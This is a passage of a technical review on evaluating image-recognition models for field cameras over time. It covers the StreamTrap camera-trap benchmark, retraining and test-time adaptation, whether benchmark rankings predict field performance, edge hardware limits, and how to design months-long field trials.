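Two periods are too few to show what happens from month to month. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much larger test. Its benchmark, StreamTrap, covers 546 fixed cameras from 17 datasets, each with more than 1,000 usable images spanning at least six months. The team divided each camera's record into 30-day intervals and merged any interval that had fewer than 200 images with a neighbouring one. After each interval, a model may train on all the labelled images so far, and the team tests it on the next interval. This repeats a chronological split, much as an operator would update the model for a real camera.

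The starting model is BioCLIP 2, which can recognise more than 800,000 species by matching images to their names. The team gave it a list of the species expected at each camera. Without any training on images from the site, it exceeded 90% balanced accuracy at 161 cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at 162. A model that works well at one site may therefore work poorly at another. But these figures compare places, and each is an average over all of a camera's intervals, so they don't show whether accuracy fell over time.

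Accuracy depends heavily on the list of species the model chooses from. On ten cameras, the team replaced the local list with all 1,096 classes in the benchmark, and BioCLIP 2's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8%. A version updated with images from each site fell much less, from 83.7% to 76.7%. Listing in advance every species that might later appear can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, especially for a model that has not trained on local images.

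### How retraining can make a model worse

Jeon and colleagues compared several ways of training on 20 cameras, chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies:

| Training on the site's images | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on all past intervals | 53.2% |
| A better recipe on all past intervals | 82.2% |
| The better recipe on all intervals, including future ones | 90.4% |

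Ordinary retraining made the model worse at all 20 cameras, by between 0.4 and 54.6 points. One reason is that a few species dominate the images. Across the benchmark, a camera's two most common classes together have about 4,500 images on average, and its two rarest have about 49. A model trained on such data learns to favour the common species and can also lose some of the general knowledge it started with.

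The better recipe addresses both problems. It leaves the original weights alone and trains only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. It also uses a training rule called balanced softmax. A classifier gives each class c a score s(c), and ordinary training turns the scores into probabilities. Balanced softmax first weights each class by n(c), its number of training images:

P(c) = n(c) × e^s(c) / Σₖ n(k) × e^s(k)

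With 900 deer and 100 foxes, equal scores give "fox" a probability of 0.1. To raise it to 0.5, the model has to learn to score "fox" 2.2 higher than "deer", since ln 9 is about 2.2. After training, the program drops the counts but the model keeps the higher score for "fox", which offsets the shortage of fox images. In a separate test on 20 cameras, either method alone changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the two together raised it from 85.9% to 90.3%.

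Some of the recipe's advantage comes from how the team scored the models. StreamTrap's test sets are class-balanced, so foxes and deer count equally even where deer are nine times as common. Balanced softmax is designed for that kind of test, while ordinary retraining favours the common species. On a camera's real output, the difference in overall accuracy could be much smaller. The benchmark also doesn't show the 14-point loss in the deer and fox example, because balanced accuracy was the same in both periods.

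The recipe did worse than the unadapted model, BioCLIP 2, at 5 of the 20 cameras in Jeon and colleagues' table, although they write that it consistently does better. At the six cameras where BioCLIP 2 scored above 84%, the results ranged from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 1.7. At the seven where it scored below 70%, the recipe added between 6 and 27 points. An operator should therefore label a few hundred local images and test the starting model on them before deciding whether to retrain it.

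Adding future intervals to the training data raised the average by another 8.2 points. The team attributes this gap mainly to changes between intervals, but this version also had more training images. Training both versions on the same number of images would show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

Training on more data even seemed to worsen results for rare species. The main tests exclude any species with fewer than ten images in an interval. When the team added these species to the tests at ten cameras, the model trained on all intervals scored 66.8%, compared with 73.1% for the unadapted model. An ecologist looking for an endangered animal might therefore get better results from the unadapted model.

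### Measuring changes in the class mix

Jeon and colleagues measure how much the class mix varies with a formula they call temporal class distribution shift, or TCDS. If p(c, j) is the share of class c in interval j, and the camera has n intervals, then

TCDS = 1/(n − 1) × Σⱼ Σ_c |p(c, j) − p(c, j+1)|

The outer sum covers each pair of neighbouring intervals, and the inner sum covers the classes. The result is 0 if the mix never changes and 2 if every interval has entirely different species from the one before. When deer fall from 90% to 50% and foxes rise from 10% to 50%, the shift is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. One camera in the paper averages 0.77 and another averages 0.12.

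The mix alone can change overall accuracy by at most half the shift between two intervals, multiplied by the gap between the best and worst class accuracies. In the deer and fox example, this limit is 0.4 × 35 = 14 points, the same as the actual loss. With more classes the actual change is usually smaller, because some species replace others that the model recognises about equally well.

TCDS doesn't show whether a change lasts. A camera that alternates between the two mixes every month scores 0.8, and so does one that changes once over two intervals. Small samples also inflate the score, because one herd that lingers in front of the camera can dominate a quiet month.

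The benchmark is also limited to images in which a detector found an animal with a confidence above 0.8, and the classifier receives a crop around that animal. This excludes many hard cases, such as a distant fox in fog, and all the empty images that might cause false alarms. The results therefore measure how well a model identifies clearly detected animals, and a complete field system would probably do worse.

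### Deciding when to update

Each update requires labels and computing time, so an operator would like to know in advance whether it will help. Jeon and colleagues collected update decisions from 80 cameras. In half of the cases updating improved accuracy on the next interval, and in the other half it did not:

| Policy | Accuracy where updating helped | Accuracy where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always update | 89.6% | 65.3% |
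| Never update | 64.6% | 86.2% |

A wrong decision led to an average loss of 21 to 25 points. The team tried to predict the right one from the model's confidence and from how far the new images were from earlier ones in the model's internal representation. Both methods chose correctly only 47 to 48% of the time, about the same as chance. They measure how unusual this month's images are, but the value of an update depends on whether next month's images will resemble this month's.

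Older versions can also become useful again. On 50 further cameras, the updated model averaged 79.8%, and choosing the best version so far for each interval raised this to 86.1%. The team chose using the test labels, which a real operator wouldn't have, and picking the best of many versions after the fact always raises the score somewhat by chance. Still, old versions take little storage, and last winter's model may be worth trying when winter returns.

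In another experiment, the team examined whether updates can eventually stop. For eight cameras with more than a year of data, they froze the model after part of the record and tested it on the remaining intervals. Accuracy was 76.2% with no training, 73.1% after a quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters. But each version was tested on different images, so accuracy may have risen after the first quarter only because the last intervals were easier. The paper also gives 84.9% for a model updated on all the intervals, which can't be a test on later data because none remain. Testing every version on the same final quarter would give a clearer answer.

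### What an update does to the evaluation

When the model changes, a graph of field accuracy no longer describes a single model. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.84 in autumn. The operator installs a new version in January, and recall in February is 0.80. The update looks like a mistake. But if the old version would have reached only 0.74 on the same February images, the update gained 6 points while conditions became harder. The gain at time t is

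gain(t) = A_new(t) − A_frozen(t)

with both versions tested on the same images, all recorded after the new version's training data. Each update needs its own comparison, because a good result for version 2 is no guarantee for version 3. Keeping the original frozen model in every comparison also shows how much it has declined, which is otherwise impossible to tell once the device stops running it.

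If the device sends back a random sample of images, and not only the new model's detections, the operator can run the frozen version on a server instead of running both models on the device.

Updates can also distort the data a camera collects. If 100 deer pass each month and a new version raises recall from 0.6 to 0.8, the count rises from 60 to 80. Someone who doesn't know about the update could report that the deer population grew by a third. Storing the model version with every detection shows whether a change in the count coincided with an update, and running both versions over the same few weeks gives a correction factor.

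### Retraining on edge servers

So far, people have supplied the labels for retraining, but for video, engineers have tried to automate the whole cycle on a server near the cameras. Ekya (2022) retrains its models at fixed intervals and divides the server's graphics chip between retraining and analyzing live video. A large "teacher" model labels a small share of the frames, short trial runs find suitable training settings, and a small model then trains on the new labels. The small model can learn the teacher's mistakes, so agreement with the teacher isn't evidence of accuracy.

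In *DIALER*, published in October 2026, Ryu and colleagues report that labelling, trial runs and retraining take 3.3 to 9 times as much computation as running the model. They compared Ekya and three newer retraining systems with DINOv3-S, a small frozen model with 21 million parameters that learned from a much larger model trained on about 1.7 billion images. They used the first half of each of four driving datasets for preparation and the second half for testing. The frozen model was right on 88.8% of objects whether the server handled one video stream or eight. The retraining systems were up to 16% less accurate, and their accuracy fell as more streams shared the chip. They used nearly all of the chip's capacity, while the frozen model used between 6% and 47%.

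This is good evidence for starting with a stronger model, but it doesn't show that retraining is useless. The retraining systems used ResNet18, an older and weaker network, so the comparison changes both the model and the method. Testing a frozen ResNet18 and a retrained DINOv3-S would separate the two effects. The test videos also came from cars moving along many different roads, so they contain plenty of variation but can't show how a frozen model would perform after a year in a camera fixed to one pole.

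DIALER is designed to correct the frozen model's most common confusions, such as trucks labelled as cars. Before deployment, its developers train small add-on networks for these pairs of classes. During use, an add-on rechecks uncertain answers using features that the main model has already computed, and larger networks check some of the remaining cases if time allows. Accuracy on trucks rose from 53.8% to 72.5%, with almost all of the gain coming from the first step, which takes little computation. Accuracy on cars fell by 0.8 points. In a stream with 70% cars and 4% trucks, these changes would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

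The system also ran on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer suitable for a roadside cabinet. Accuracy on the rare classes was 74.2% with one video stream. With three streams, the main model alone missed its one-second deadline in 76% of cases, so the team considers two streams the limit. Such a device would have little computing capacity left for retraining. DIALER works without retraining, but it corrects only confusions that the team found beforehand, and Ryu and colleagues accept that new classes or large changes may still require retraining.

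### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to each new batch of images during use, without labels. The simplest version recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its internal values, which can compensate for darker or noisier images. Tent also changes some of the weights to make the model's predictions more confident. It does this by lowering their entropy, H = −Σ p × ln p, which is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. This can help the model adapt to new conditions when its predictions are right, but it also reinforces wrong predictions, and the altered weights carry over to the next batch.

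Over a long run, these errors can build up until the model gives the same few answers to everything. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, call a model "collapsed" once it is less accurate than it would have been without adaptation. They tested methods on photos with artificial noise, blur and weather, first in a standard test of 750,000 images and then in runs of 7.5 million. At one image per second, that is about 9 days and 87 days. These are average accuracies for tests of roughly similar difficulty:

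| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recalculated averages only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb (regular resets) | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA was among the best methods in the shorter test but almost useless in the longer one. EATA, which keeps the weights close to their original values, still worked in the longer test, but it was less accurate than the unadapted model when the team used a different kind of network. RDumb restores the original weights every 1,000 batches, so errors have little time to accumulate. Recalculating the averages also avoided collapse, probably because it starts afresh with each batch.

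Shorter runs have given more favourable results. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports no collapse for three methods, including Tent, over 256 batches. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) describes a method that stayed stable without resets over 112,500 images, or about 31 hours at one image per second. In *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022), Tent soon deteriorated over repeated cycles of the same images, while CoTTA kept improving. But CoTTA eventually collapsed in the tests by Press and colleagues, so a good result over a short run doesn't show that a method will remain stable for a season. Collapse is not inevitable, but a method needs testing over at least as many images as the camera will process.

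Fixed resets also erase useful adjustments. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset only when the model's answers become unusually concentrated on a few classes, starting with the layers nearest the output. They report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hardest version of the long test.

In the field, however, a model's answers can be correct even when they are nearly all the same. If a camera sees mostly deer in January, a model that answers "deer" nearly every time may be working well, and resetting it would needlessly discard its adjustments. The benchmarks by Press and colleagues don't reproduce such long runs of one species because their images are drawn at random from a standard photo collection.

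Changing a model's weights on a small device takes more memory and computation than running a fixed model, and a chip built only to run converted 8-bit models may not be able to do it at all. A device may also collect images too slowly. Press and colleagues used batches of 64 images, and a wildlife camera that photographs ten animals a day would need almost a week to fill one. By then the weather may have changed.

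Evaluation also becomes harder, because the model can change with every batch and two identical cameras may soon have different weights. An operator would have to save the weights regularly and compare each saved copy with the frozen model on later labelled images. If nobody collects those labels, a collapsed model could keep producing high-confidence predictions for months.

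## Whether a better benchmark score predicts better field performance

Someone choosing a model for a camera often has several candidates, a published score for each, and no labelled images from the site. Picking the top scorer could be the right choice even if every candidate does much worse outdoors. The case for it rests on three premises:

1. Models keep their order when the images change.
2. Changes in the field resemble the changes under which researchers have seen models keep their order.
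3. Limited hardware and dirty lenses affect all candidates alike.

If all three are true, the best model on the benchmark is also the best for the field. The evidence supports the first when scores are far apart but not when they are close, and the third is often false.

### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of web photos in 1,000 categories, and accuracy on it has long been a standard measure of image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals, hired online workers to check the labels, and sampled 10,000 images. They then tested models ranging from a method that predates modern neural networks to the best models of 2018.

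Every model scored lower, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line described the results well, with accuracies in percent:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Because the slope is above 1, an improvement on the old test set came with a slightly larger one on the new set. This is evidence against the suspicion that the gains came only from tuning models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old set.

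The ranking stayed nearly the same overall but changed at the top. The leading model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, although both scored 72.2%. With 10,000 images, each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the test can't separate models this close. Label errors add to the uncertainty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) cites an audit of ten test sets in which such errors could change model rankings.

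Models can keep the same ranking while their performance drops sharply. At the Aalborg harbour, YOLOv5 outperformed Faster R-CNN in every month tested, although both did much worse in some months than in others. An operator who needs a recall of 0.80 has to know each model's recall in the field, as well as its rank.

### Thousands of models on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models on images like those they had trained on and on images that differed in some way. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the second score that a straight line through the results accounts for:

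| Training images | Changed test images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The test set rebuilt by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Other wildlife cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other wildlife cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | The same kind of photos with random noise | 0.44 |

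The relationship was weakest for some kinds of artificial noise and for images of tissue samples from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one. For wildlife cameras, the relationship also differed between pre-trained models and models trained from scratch, so a single trend line would give wrong predictions for one group or the other.

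Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines appear. They stretch the accuracy scale with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, which turns 50% into 0 and 95% into 1.64. In an idealised two-class problem, the two accuracies then follow approximately

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where a depends on how far apart the classes are and how much they spread after the change. If a is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 90% falls to 81.5%. Both lose a lot, but the better model stays ahead. The theory assumes that the change has nothing to do with what distinguishes the models. If one candidate trained on foggy images and another did not, fog breaks this assumption.

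The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when mislabelled or otherwise noisy training data is combined with irrelevant features, the models with the best ordinary test scores can do worst on changed data. For a wildlife camera, the irrelevant features could be details of the background. The paper does not show how often this reversal occurs in practice.

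A high R² can also hide changes in rank among the best models, which are usually the ones an operator is choosing between. If scores range from 30% to 90%, a scatter of two or three points hardly affects the fit, but it can reorder five models that all score between 86% and 89%.

### Practical tasks and newer models

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% and trained each one further on six practical tasks. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, an extra 10 points on ImageNet went with about 3 more points on microscope images of proteins, 1 more on wildlife-camera images, and half a point or less on the other four tasks. The wildlife test images came from the same camera locations as the training images, so the test did not measure the effect of moving to a new site.

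Most models already scored above 99% at identifying land use from satellite images, so they had little left to gain, but that doesn't explain the other results. On images of diabetic eye disease, more varied training images and other changes improved the score even though newer networks did not. In a competition to recognise diseases of cassava leaves, the winner reported 89.5% for EfficientNet B4 and 89.4% for MobileNet, a lighter network designed for phones that would be the obvious choice on a small device.

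The newest of those models date from about 2022. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 more recent models on nine ecology tasks, with images ranging from wildlife-camera photos to plankton under a microscope. The models stayed frozen, and only a simple classifier on top was trained on each task. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in the average ecology score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.55 for all models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. The second figure has a wide uncertainty range, from 0.15 to 0.65.

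Stevens converts 0.42 into a roughly 30% chance that the model with the higher ImageNet score is the worse one for ecology. The formula used, (1 − 0.42)/2, is exact for a different measure of rank agreement. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance is closer to 36%. Some of the leading models differ greatly on wildlife-camera images:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Wildlife-camera score (F1) |
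|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 30.5 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7 | 20.5 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 24.7 |

DINOv2 and AIMv2 have the same ImageNet accuracy, but their F1 scores on wildlife camera images differ by 10 points. The F1 scores are low partly because rare species count as much as common ones. Training the whole model on each task would probably raise the scores and might change how the models rank. Most of these models are too large for a small field device.

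For detectors that can run quickly, the best recent comparison is by Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*. They trained detectors on COCO and on each of the 100 varied datasets in a collection called RF100-VL. These are mAP50:95 scores:

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | COCO | Average of 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 nano | 3.2 | 35.2 | 55.0 |
| YOLOv8 medium | 25.9 | 47.3 | 56.5 |
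| D-FINE nano | 3.8 | 42.7 | 58.2 |
| D-FINE medium | 19.2 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RF-DETR medium | about 34 | 54.7 | 61.7 |

YOLOv8 medium scored 12.1 points higher than YOLOv8 nano on COCO but only 1.5 points higher on the other datasets. D-FINE nano scored 4.6 points lower than YOLOv8 medium on COCO but 1.7 points higher on the other datasets, with about a seventh of the parameters. Anyone who chose between D-FINE nano and YOLOv8 medium by COCO score would probably get a larger detector that is less accurate on other data.

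Robinson and colleagues conclude that recent detectors have become too specialised for COCO. Their example is D-FINE, which scores 0.2 points lower than its predecessor, RT-DETR, on the 100 datasets when measured by mAP50. But on the stricter mAP50:95, D-FINE still leads by 1.0 point, compared with 6.0 on COCO. The six medium-sized detectors they tested kept the same order, except that D-FINE and RF-DETR swapped first and second place. Several of the team work at Roboflow, which developed RF-DETR. An average over 100 datasets can also hide much larger changes on a single one.

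*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) points out that if the order of two models does reverse between two sites, no single score can rank them correctly at both. A better general benchmark would not solve this, so the operator needs information about the particular site.

### Artificial fog and real fog

Researchers can add simulated bad weather to a benchmark. ImageNet-C, from 2019, applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to ImageNet's test photos, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each comes at five severity levels, giving 75 altered versions of the test set.

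A severity level is a setting in a program, so level 3 fog does not correspond to a specific visibility in metres, and it may do more or less harm than level 3 blur. The effect also depends on the original images. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kinds of damage to two collections of thermal images. It used level 5 for one but recommends no more than level 2 for the other, because compression had already degraded those images.

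Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial damage with real bad conditions. They took models trained to label every pixel of ordinary street scenes and tested them on artificially damaged street images at level 3, then on real images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows how closely the models' scores on the two kinds of images were correlated:

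| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to collect images in bad conditions. The average correlation supports this for a rough comparison of models, but the results for individual conditions don't support it for a particular site. The squared correlation for fog shows that scores on artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores on real fog. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness effect in ImageNet-C makes images brighter.

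The averages can also hide what matters at one site. Medeiros and colleagues started with a detector trained on colour photos and adapted it to find pedestrians in thermal images. One version retrained all its weights, while another retrained only the final layers. A third averaged the original and fully retrained weights, which adds no computation when the detector runs. These are mAP50 scores, with the damage at level 5:

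| Test images | All weights retrained | Final layers retrained | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93.7 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Artificial fog | 50.9 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Artificial snow | 13.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.0 | 51.5 | 10.6 |
| Average of 14 kinds of damage | 56.4 | 71.0 | 75.1 |

The fully retrained version beat the one with new final layers by 1.9 points on undamaged images but trailed it by 36 in artificial fog. If these scores carried over to a real site and could be averaged, fog in 5% of the images would cancel the fully retrained version's advantage. The version with averaged weights looks like the best overall choice, but it nearly failed when contrast was low. Low contrast is a real problem for thermal cameras because of thermal crossover, but the test lowers contrast across the whole image, while crossover on a real evening may hide only the person.

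Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar images, because models trained on huge web collections have already seen many blurred and compressed images. LAION-C replaces these distortions with six stranger ones, such as building the picture from small tiles or covering parts of it with stickers. In a test of nine models, the standard deviation of the scores was about 27%, compared with about 10% on other tests of this kind.

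That makes LAION-C useful for studying how well models generalise, but not necessarily for choosing one for a river. For an operator, it matters more that the test images resemble the site than that they are new to the model. A model that can handle fog because its training photos included fog is just as useful there as one that handles fog without having seen it in training, and a river camera will never encounter LAION-C's mosaic distortion.

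### Tests divided by place and time

Other benchmarks use real changes. WILDS, which supplied the wildlife, satellite and hospital images for Miller and colleagues, keeps some places or periods out of the training data. Its wildlife test uses images from cameras at locations left out of training. This helps predict how a model will perform on its first day at a new site, but not how it will perform there eight months later.

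The satellite test covers later years and scores each model on the region where it does worst. Its strong correlation is good evidence that models can keep their ranking as years pass. But the changes in satellite images, such as new buildings, differ from those that affect field cameras, such as algae on the window or a bush growing in front of a roadside camera.

Wild-Time, a 2022 collection, tests models on data from later periods than their training data. Its two image tasks use satellite photos and American school yearbook portraits. The portraits show decades of change in hairstyles, clothes and photography, but they come from many cameras, so they can't show how one installation ages.

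StreamTrap is more relevant because it follows fixed wildlife cameras in chronological order, though it tests only clearly detected animals. The thermal-camera challenges at Aalborg compare many teams' detectors month by month, but at only one harbour. A stronger test of the second premise would rank the same compact models every month at many sites.

### A large and a small model on the same board

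Suppose a large model has a recall of 0.90 on the benchmark and a small one has 0.86. Both run on the same solar-powered board, which draws 10 watts with the large model and 5 with the small one. On a summer day the panel supplies 240 watt-hours, enough to run either model for 24 hours. On a winter day it supplies 120, enough to run the small model for 24 hours but the large one for only 12. If animals pass evenly through the day and night, the large model detects 0.90 × 12/24 = 45% of them in winter and the small one detects 86%.

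These figures are invented, but the ranking changes with no difference in accuracy per image. An operator could recover some of the loss by running the large model only when a motion sensor triggers it. A fair comparison would then have to evaluate the two complete systems and count the animals that the sensor misses.

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Beyond aggregate scores*, tested six compact models on a Jetson Nano, a small computer often used at the edge. The task was to tell whether a driver's eyes were open. The models trained on close-up infrared images of eyes, and Florez-Zela then tested them on similar images of new people and on a different collection of colour images. The time in the table is the limit within which the board processed 95% of eye pairs:

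| Model | F1, similar images | F1, different collection | Time per pair of eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.979 | 0.603 | 23.6 ms |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.975 | 0.777 | 52.7 ms |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.963 | 0.555 | 46.9 ms |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.957 | 0.207 | 12.7 ms |

MobileNetV3 and DeiT-Tiny scored almost equally on the first test, but DeiT-Tiny scored 17 points higher on the second. DeiT-Tiny was also the fastest of the six models on a laptop's graphics chip but only fifth on the Jetson, where it missed the 33.3-millisecond deadline. No model met both the deadline and the basic safety requirement of recognising at least half of the examples of each class under every kind of artificial damage, so the right decision was to choose none of them.

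Image preparation also affected the models' ranking on the second collection. On a matched subset, DeiT-Tiny led MobileNetV3 by 0.744 to 0.547 in colour, but MobileNetV3 led by 0.776 to 0.759 after the images were converted to grey. The study shows that rankings can change easily, though its exact rankings may not hold elsewhere because the first test covered only five people, each model was trained only once, and the second collection labelled blinks instead of closed eyes.

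Converting models to run on a chip can also change how they rank. Robinson and colleagues compared published COCO scores with results from the converted models on a data-centre graphics card. With 16-bit numbers, YOLOv8 medium fell from a published 50.2 to 47.3 while RT-DETR stayed at 49.0, so YOLOv8 medium went from 1.2 points ahead to 1.7 points behind. D-FINE fell from 55.1 to 0.5 until the team changed an export setting, so a very low score after conversion may reflect a fixable error rather than a poor model.

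Dirt doesn't affect all models equally. In tests by Park and colleagues, SoMA did better than DINOv2 through clean glass but worse through mud at 5 cm. A model with a high benchmark score can also be too slow to use. LENS-Net scored highest on still images of traffic signs but was far too slow for driving when run on the Jetson's main processor.

### What a fixed benchmark does better than a field trial

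Field trials also have serious weaknesses. A trial may take months, and better models may appear before it ends. Like a benchmark ranking, a ranking from one site may not hold elsewhere. The model that performs best at a quiet forest camera may do worse than others at a busy farm. Using one site's ranking instead of ImageNet's could therefore lead to a worse choice for every other site.

A benchmark is easy to run again, and laboratories in different countries can use the same images. Testing models on the same images also makes small differences in accuracy easier to measure. Suppose one model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and another classifies 880 of them correctly. Only the first model is right on 40 of the images, and only the second is right on 20. The difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it is probably real. If each model instead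 processed its own 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A field trial can have the same advantage if it stores images and runs every candidate model on them.

There is also good evidence that progress on a benchmark carries over to other datasets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a comparison of six important learning methods on ImageNet and on ImageNot, a dataset of similar size but very different content. Accuracy differed between the two, but the methods brought similar gains on both. This supports using benchmarks to decide which broad methods deserve attention, but gives much less support for choosing a model because it scores one point higher.

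### Choosing with a benchmark

A benchmark is most useful for narrowing a list of candidate models. The operator can first convert each model for the board, run it there, and remove those that miss the limits on time, memory or power. Scores on several datasets similar to the task can then reduce the list further. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found that on four of their six tasks, including one with wildlife camera images, the average score on the other practical datasets predicted the ranking of models significantly better than the ImageNet score did.

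The shortlist should include different kinds of models as well as the highest scorers. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) reports that none of the 23 models tested ranked in the top three on all 14 medical tasks. For classification and regression, a method designed to predict the best candidates left the winner out of its three-model shortlists. A large model, a small one and one trained on similar images would therefore make a better shortlist than three near-identical leaders. A few hundred labelled images from the site can then help choose between them.

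Fixed images are also useful for regression tests, which check whether a new version has broken something that worked before. The images don't need to represent the field perfectly for this. The engineer should compare the answers for each image as well as the average score, because an update can fix 50 images and break 50 others without changing the average.

Benchmarks can also reveal weaknesses before anyone installs a camera. MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 classified every open eye in Florez-Zela's test as closed under even mild artificial noise. That is enough reason not to use either in a dark car without further training and testing. DeiT-Tiny scored 0.969 with the same noise, but this doesn't show that it would work well with a real camera at night.

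## How to run a field trial that lasts months

A few hundred labelled images from a site can help an operator choose a model, but they only show conditions during the weeks when they were taken. A longitudinal field trial checks whether the model stays accurate by measuring it in the same way at regular intervals for months or years. The cameras, the model's weights, and the rules for choosing and labelling images stay the same throughout, because changing any of them can change the score even if nothing at the site has changed.

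Keeping the same cameras matters because sites differ so much. Suppose three cameras have recalls of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 in spring, and each loses 3 points by autumn. Comparing each camera with itself shows the 3-point loss. If the team measured only the two best cameras in spring and only the two worst in autumn, the average would fall from 0.90 to 0.77, and 10 of those 13 points would come from switching cameras.

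### Studies that resemble a longitudinal trial

A long demonstration shows that a system keeps running, but even a year-long one leaves accuracy unknown if nobody labels images along the way. *YUTELA* (2026), a paper on a system that looks for unusual events in surveillance video, describes "long-term real-world operation" at four sites. The run lasted 170 hours, about a week, and tested runtime performance and the process for updating models.

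An acceptance test checks a system once, before people rely on it. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a wildlife alarm that identified African species with 90.1% accuracy on images from three countries outside its training data. In bench tests, it sent alerts about 6 seconds after an upload finished. The paper lists the measurements still needed before these results count as field evidence, including the delay with real cellular cameras and stability over several weeks. The team would measure precision and recall by replaying existing datasets, so even completing every measurement on the list would not show whether accuracy lasts at any one camera.

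Testing on an archive split by date comes closer to a long field trial, because the images span years. In *Developing custom computer vision models with Njobvu‐AI*, Appel, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used wildlife camera images from Nkhotakota Wildlife Reserve, Malawi, taken from November 2018 to September 2020, to develop a detector for 37 kinds of animal. They then tested it on about 3.5 million images from the following three years. Its precision averaged 0.64 and its recall 0.76 across species and confidence thresholds.

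These figures cover the whole test period at once, so they can't show a trend. They also mix later dates with new places. Of the 189 camera stations, 91 supplied images to both sets, 31 only to the training set and 67 only to the test set. Scoring the 91 shared stations month by month would show change over time much better, and the archive may already hold the images needed. But an archive can't supply details that nobody recorded, such as when someone wiped a lens. Replaying stored images also leaves out lost connections and hardware failures, as *Scout* (2026) acknowledges about its own test on images from 30 camera locations.

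### Running on a device and working in a field

In farming research, the word "deployment" can mislead because it doesn't always mean a physical one. Samanta, Saha and Ghosh (2026), in *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture*, reviewed 28 studies and found enough detail in 15 to compare their deployments. They classified ten of the 15 as physical deployments, three as simulations, one as a concept and one as a review.

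In this classification, "physical" means that the model ran on the actual device and someone measured its memory use, speed, energy use or throughput. A test on a laboratory bench can qualify. The main results listed for the ten are figures such as accuracy, milliseconds per image and model size, and none of them tracks accuracy over a season. The categories don't separate an afternoon of bench testing from a year of use in a field, so they can't show how many of the systems had lasting field validation. Samanta and colleagues describe a persistent gap between running a model on a development board and operating reliably on a farm, and they call for evaluations over several seasons.

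A newer device has the same gap. *AgriDefend* (2026) presents a $205 unit that detects crop stress before people can see it. The team validated it in one greenhouse drought trial with ten pots of wild radish. They acknowledge this limit and name open-field trials at several sites as the next step.

### Decisions to make before installation

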